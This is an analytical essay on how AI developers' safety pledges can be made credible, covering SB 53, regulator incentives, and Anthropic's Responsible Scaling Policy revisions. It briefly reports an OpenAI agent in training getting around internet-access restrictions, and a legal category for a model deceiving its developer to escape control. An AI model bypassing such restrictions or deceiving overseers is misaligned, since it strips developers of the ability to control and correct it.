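These rules have gaps. Most of the incidents they cover involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in at another company's servers might not count. One category requires no harm, but it applies only if a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident reports are also confidential, and from 2027 the public will see only anonymised summaries. The state may therefore learn about failures that customers never hear of, and though it can still fine the developer, those failures won't damage the developer's reputation.

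Independent auditors could tell customers more if they had an incentive to investigate thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to private regulators that governments license and AI companies must use. A regulator can invest in good detection tools or save the money. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding how carefully to work.

Paying regulators only when they catch someone discourages them from buying tools good enough to deter companies. Suppose good tools cost 1 and a government pays 5 for every catch. If the tools deter companies, there is nothing to catch and the regulator loses 1, so it is better off doing nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time except when they miss unsafe work that they should have found. With a regular payment of 2, a regulator with good tools earns 1. One without them sees companies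 cut corners and loses its payment if the government finds out. The scheme's weakness is that the government needs enough expertise of its own to discover what the regulators missed.

Governments can also increase what a developer loses by breaking its word. Arbel recommends tax credits for safety research, priority in government purchasing, easier security clearances and public honours, partly because they are easier to pass than penalties. In the customer model with no law and q at 0.25, a benefit worth 1 per period to developers with clean records raises the limit from 5 to 5.5, as much as a fine of 4 does. But the government has to withdraw the benefit after a breach, because a tax credit that continues regardless makes safety work cheaper without giving the developer more to lose.

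Such rewards need careful checking because research that makes a model more capable can look like safety research. Arbel admits that telling them apart is the most serious problem with subsidies. He also uses OpenAI to show why public promises alone may not be enough. The company committed a fifth of its existing computing power to a safety team but, according to Arbel, left the team with only 1 or 2 per cent. A credit tied to audited computing power would have made that shortfall visible and expensive.

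### Weak rules and strong ones

A rule can also reduce safety by changing which company works on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Both companies can add safety, and customers pay more for safer products, but each further unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

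In the simplest version of their model, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies their formulas to two companies that share revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Safety from the model's creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
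| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the two companies reach a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The rule guarantees the creator that the specialist will do the work if the creator doesn't, so the creator stops investing in safety and the specialist does just enough to comply. The specialist also loses most of its profit. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe.

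Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires under any revenue split that gives each company a share. They find the same effect in simulations where companies also invest in performance. SB 53 should largely avoid this effect because its duties fall on the companies that train frontier models. The danger is greater with rules that cover particular uses, such as medicine or hiring, but not the general model.

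Stronger rules for both companies have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this result by agreement alone, because once the creator has provided 0.5, the specialist earns 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by going on to 1. The creator can foresee this, so it would not rely on the specialist's promise to go on to 1. The law makes that promise credible by preventing the specialist from stopping early.

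The specialist has a reason to want this law because customers pay for the extra safety. If a safeguard mainly protects people who aren't customers, companies might earn nothing extra from it, and a strict minimum would then only cost them money. The minimum could still be worth imposing to protect those people, but the companies would have good reason to oppose it.

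## How to word and structure a pledge so that it holds

A strict legal minimum can make a promise credible by taking away the option to stop early. Most safety pledges have no such law behind them, so their strength depends on when they apply, how the developer words them, who judges whether it has kept them, and what it would lose by breaking them.

### Promises with an "if" in them

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, meaning it can do some dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the developer until a model reaches the threshold. For the same reason, signing one proves little. Suppose a developer would lose 20 units of value from a pause and sees a 10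 per cent chance of ever having to make one. Signing the commitment gives up only 2 units on average, but the developer loses the full 20 if a model does reach the threshold.

How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on its rivals, who may use the time to get ahead. Suppose a developer's reputation is worth 8 to it, so it will keep any promise that makes it lose no more than 8. It loses 4 from a ten-week pause if its rivals pause too, and 20 if they race.

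| Pledge | If rivals pause | If rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for ten weeks whatever happens | Pauses, at a cost of 4 | Breaks its word |
| Pause for ten weeks only if rivals do | Pauses, at a cost of 4 | Keeps its word by racing |
| Pause for three weeks whatever happens, and for seven more if rivals pause | Pauses, at a cost of 4 | Pauses for three weeks, at a cost of 6 |

If rivals race, the developer breaks the unconditional pledge and loses a reputation that could have supported smaller promises. The second row's pledge depends on what rivals do, so the developer always has enough incentive to keep it, but it protects nobody during a race. The third row's pledge gives the public a little protection even then. Each week of pausing while rivals race lowers the developer's payoff by 2, so the developer could promise up to four weeks unconditionally.

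Conditional pledges have another weakness. If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can race forever without breaking their word. They could instead agree on a starting date and have an auditor confirm beforehand that both are ready to stop. Or one could pause for a single week and extend the pause only if the other followed. If the other didn't, the first would have lost 2 instead of 20.

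### Terms that can change

A pledge means little if the developer can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. But AI changes every few months, so a fixed rule may soon require the wrong thing, and a developer that foresees this will be reluctant to sign.

One compromise is to let the developer tighten its rules immediately but loosen them only after a notice period. In the example, a developer that announced mid-race that it was dropping its promise to pause would still have to pause until the notice period ended. At a cost of 2 per week, it would honour at most four weeks' notice. That is short, but customers and regulators could respond before the developer resumed work.

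In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises only to publish changes "prior to or on" the day they take effect. The board has to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Changing the policy can be slow in practice. Karnofsky began pressing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it appeared. But outsiders can't rely on resistance inside a company to slow a change, because they can't see how much there is.

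### Precise words and vague ones

A precise term lets outsiders recognise a breach without much argument, as xAI's numerical limit on lying did, but it also turns harmless slips into breaches. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its policy lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Outsiders could have caught the late tests, which hardly mattered, by checking the dates, but they would have had trouble noticing the incomplete tests, which might have missed a dangerous ability.

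Precise numbers are also hard to choose for dangers nobody has encountered yet. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold safety margin in training effort between models that would trigger a warning and models that would be dangerous. Anthropic later conceded that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it dropped the figure from the next version. Karnofsky adds that staff who find a rigid requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

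Version 3.0 often asks for "a strong argument" that a risk is under control. This wording will still apply when something unexpected happens, but it lets the company decide which arguments are strong. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a precise procedure around the argument, even if the standard for the argument itself stays vague. For example, when Anthropic sends a Risk Report for outside review, the reviewers must receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Customers who can't judge the argument can still see whether the review appeared.

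### Who decides whether the developer kept its word

Under version 2.2 of the policy (May 2025), Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether safeguards were sufficient. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, one of them decided what it meant. Under version 3.0 the same two people still make the final decision, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway.

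Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. At first Anthropic chose them after consulting the board and the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve the choice and to ask for further reviews.

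Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not commit to outside review sooner. A reviewer who has seen secret information can publish an unfair verdict, and the company may be unable to answer it without revealing that information. Qualified reviewers without ties to Anthropic are also scarce, partly because its employees are possible donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. These difficulties are real, but a developer that waits until it has a very dangerous model will have to solve them when a delay would do the most damage.

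A reviewer with a veto would protect the public more but also cost the developer more. If the reviewer wrongly blocked one safe release in ten, and each such mistake cost the developer 20, the veto would cost an average of 2 per release, a quarter of what this developer's reputation can support.

### What stands behind the promise

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is either impossible or very costly. A developer can bind itself by depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if it breaks its promise. If the deposit is 12 and the developer's good name is worth 8, it has 20 to lose, and it would then pause for ten weeks even while rivals raced. If the third party could prove a breach only half the time, the deposit would have to be 24 to have the same effect.

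Refunds that a developer owes its customers under a contract work the same way. Corporate structure can instead give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from the breach, as OpenAI tried to do with its safety committee when it restructured.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. It calls the most drastic steps foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. An AI developer comes closest to one when it deletes a model. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if the model needed stronger security and Anthropic could not protect them well enough.

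Strong backing also holds a developer to a promise that turns out to be a mistake. A developer with 12 on deposit might pause while a reckless competitor took the lead, even if this made the public less safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems can prevent people from changing course when the stakes are high. Deposits therefore work better for promises that will remain sensible whatever rivals do, such as admitting inspectors.

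### Tied hands and costs already paid

The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

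A developer ties its hands when it makes a deposit that it will get back if it keeps its promise. It sinks costs when it delays a model or builds a more secure data centre. The audience can use a sunk cost to judge whether a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer would gain 15 from being thought careful, while a careless one would gain only 10 because people would soon discover that it was careless. Only the careful developer would then spend 12 to be thought careful.

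A delay last year is evidence about a developer's character or circumstances, but the money the developer spent on it is gone and gives it no further reason to keep its next promise. A deposit that it would forfeit by breaking that promise does give it a reason.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that the usual focus on stated commitments is too narrow. Outsiders can also learn from what organisations routinely do, or from whether they agree to audits. This matters most to people who lack the power to demand a promise.

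### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, in version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

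Version 1.0 did not make this promise conditional on what rivals did. In a footnote meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that the dangers of other companies' models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would justify the change publicly as far as possible.

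Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but made the testing rules more flexible, so that Anthropic had to run full tests every six months instead of every three. Version 2.1, in March 2025, withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, an approach Anthropic now considered too complicated.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the security standard for the third safety level, so that Anthropic no longer had to protect a model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not require such protection. It first applied the third level's safeguards to a model that same month.

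By then the policy also had a broader exception, in a footnote. If another leading developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. This condition about rivals became central in 2026.

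| Version | When Anthropic would pause | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fell behind its models | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training outgrew its security | A reckless rival could justify weaker safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it was clearly ahead, or if rivals had strong safeguards that it could not yet match | Whether there was any duty to delay |

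On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not yet reached one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later it released version 3.0, which divided the old policy into the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

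Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" but not necessarily a delay.

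The demand for strong evidence makes the second promise much weaker than it looks. Suppose each of four competitors has a 90 per cent chance of having strong safeguards and, if it has them, a 70 per cent chance of being able to prove it to Anthropic. There is a 66 per cent chance that all four have strong safeguards, but only a 16 per cent chance that Anthropic has proof for all four.

If the promise instead applied unless Anthropic had proof that a competitor was unsafe, and Anthropic could prove this 70 per cent of the time, the promise would apply in 75 per cent of cases. But in 9 per cent of all cases, Anthropic would be holding back while an unsafe competitor went ahead undetected. Karnofsky gives this kind of risk as a reason not to make the promise stricter.

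### An honest revision or a broken promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Karnofsky goes further and says that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He thinks some competitors would welcome such a pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a developer can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and a company that paused during that time might look alarmist.

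He also argues that a promise is better at directing a company's work when its goal is achievable. He credits the old policy with protections against people who try to trick Claude into helping with biological or chemical weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable, so many teams worked towards it. The safeguards for the next levels would have required security against hostile states, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. A target that far out of reach gave employees little idea of what to do next.

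Critics can make most of their case from the company's own documents. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic stressed that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. It could have used the argument about rivals in 2023, but it rejected a version of it then. It later dropped the promise when, by Karnofsky's account, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he points out that its policy always allowed for revision.

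In the example, keeping the old promise during a race required a sacrifice of 20, but Anthropic's reputation could sustain only 8. If the example matches Anthropic's real situation, the company replaced a promise it would have broken with smaller ones it could keep. It did this openly and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had arisen. Punishing such honesty would teach other developers to leave unrealistic promises in place until they broke them.

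On the less charitable reading, Anthropic gained trust and probably recruits from a grand promise for more than two years, then withdrew it just as keeping it was about to become burdensome. Anthropic never literally broke the promise, but a promise that a developer can withdraw just before it becomes burdensome gives the public little more protection than one the developer breaks.

The policy texts fit the first reading better on whether the promise was sustainable, and the second better on what Anthropic led people to expect. The public also gained something from the original policy. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. It is reasonable to keep trusting Anthropic's small, checkable promises, but to give no credit to any promise that would be ruinous for one company to keep alone.

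Anthropic has revised its policy more often since the version 3.0 rewrite. It issued three new versions in the 29 months before the rewrite and four in the five months after it, up to version 3.4 in July 2026. Some of these changes were improvements, such as the Trust's new powers over outside review. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is true of any company and doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

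### The pauses and matching pledges of 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators to work inside their companies, coordinate on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

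This kept each developer from waiting for the other, probably because a developer loses little by admitting evaluators even if no rival follows. Slowing down puts a developer at a serious disadvantage unless its rivals do the same, so Amodei's second and third steps depended on others' agreement.

Outsiders can check the pledge on evaluators by asking which organisation has people inside each company, since when, and what it may publish. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. An evaluator that publishes such findings is more useful to the public than one that only certifies compliance.

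OpenAI's pauses were sacrifices it had already begun to make, rather than promises. The first had ended by August 28, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it decides when the pause ends.

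On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This decision is easier to verify than a pause in training because anyone can see whether a company is selling a model. But in both cases, as in August, the company had its own reasons to stop.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that it was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal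 systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

By his account, leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. The company could bear the delay more easily than it could have earlier in the year, because it had raised $81 billion from its share offering less than two weeks before. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company's shares were up 8 per cent at $99. The rise doesn't show that the delay did no harm, since investors may have expected worse news or thought that rivals would slow down too.

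Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Like the short unconditional pause in the earlier example, the wait is about as long as a developer might accept while competing with rivals. Outsiders cannot see when the company starts using a model internally, but an evaluator inside the company could.

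| Move | Kind of signal | Who can check it | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Promise | The evaluators and their readers | METR published a first study in November |
| OpenAI matches this | Promise | The evaluators and their readers | Pledged in September |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Cost already paid | Mainly OpenAI | Over by 28 August |
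| OpenAI pauses training in September | Cost paid, with an end that OpenAI decides | Mainly OpenAI | In force in late September |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Cost paid while it lasts | Anyone | Rollout halted in late September |
| Anthropic delays training | Cost paid, with a promise to extend if necessary | Staff and evaluators | Delayed until at least January 2027 |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Cost paid while it lasts | Anyone | In force on 30 November |
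| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build others | Promise | Staff and evaluators | Announced on 30 November |

Anthropic announced a pause only on "general" releases, so it can still offer advanced models to selected customers, as it did with Mythos 5.2 in December. People who took the announcement to mean a halt to all new models might wrongly accuse the company of breaking its word.

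Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like the old one would make any leading developer slow down much on its own. The November delay doesn't contradict him, because no rule required it. It does show that Anthropic would make some sacrifice without having promised to, which supports the charitable reading of the February rewrite. But Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", and that if Anthropic came to think it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This promises the largest sacrifice a developer could make, and it depends on the company's own belief about safety.

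### How much to ask for

An audience rarely knows the most costly promise that a developer's reputation can sustain. Suppose that this limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12, that the developer will agree to whatever the audience asks, and that a kept promise is worth as much to the audience as it costs the developer. A broken promise is worth nothing and may destroy the reputation that would have supported later promises. The table shows the audience's average gain, with and without subtracting 4 for those lost later promises when a promise is broken.

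| Cost of the promise | Chance that the developer keeps it | Average gain, ignoring later promises | Average gain, counting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 75% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 25% | 2.5 | −0.5 |

An audience that cared only about the current promise would ask for 6. One that also needs to rely on the developer's promises next year should ask for 4, even though the developer could probably deliver more. Asking for 8, the average limit, is a mistake in both cases. If the audience asks for 6 and the developer delivers, the audience learns that the limit is at least 6 and can safely ask for 6 again, provided circumstances don't change. But if the audience asks for more each time the developer keeps a promise, the developer will have less reason to keep the next one.

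Regulators and customers can also get more from a developer's existing reputation by choosing promises that put it at little disadvantage against rivals. They can ask for outside evaluators, dated reports, and a few weeks' notice before the developer loosens a rule. Each of these also makes breaches of other promises easier to see. They can ask for longer pauses that apply only if rivals pause too, and should settle in advance who will decide whether rivals have paused.

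Sometimes the public needs a developer to pause even though pausing would cost it 20. If the developer's reputation can only support a promise that costs up to 8, a more solemn promise would not help. The public could demand a deposit of 12 to cover the difference. Or it could press rivals to pause too, which would lower the developer's cost to 4, an amount its reputation can support.
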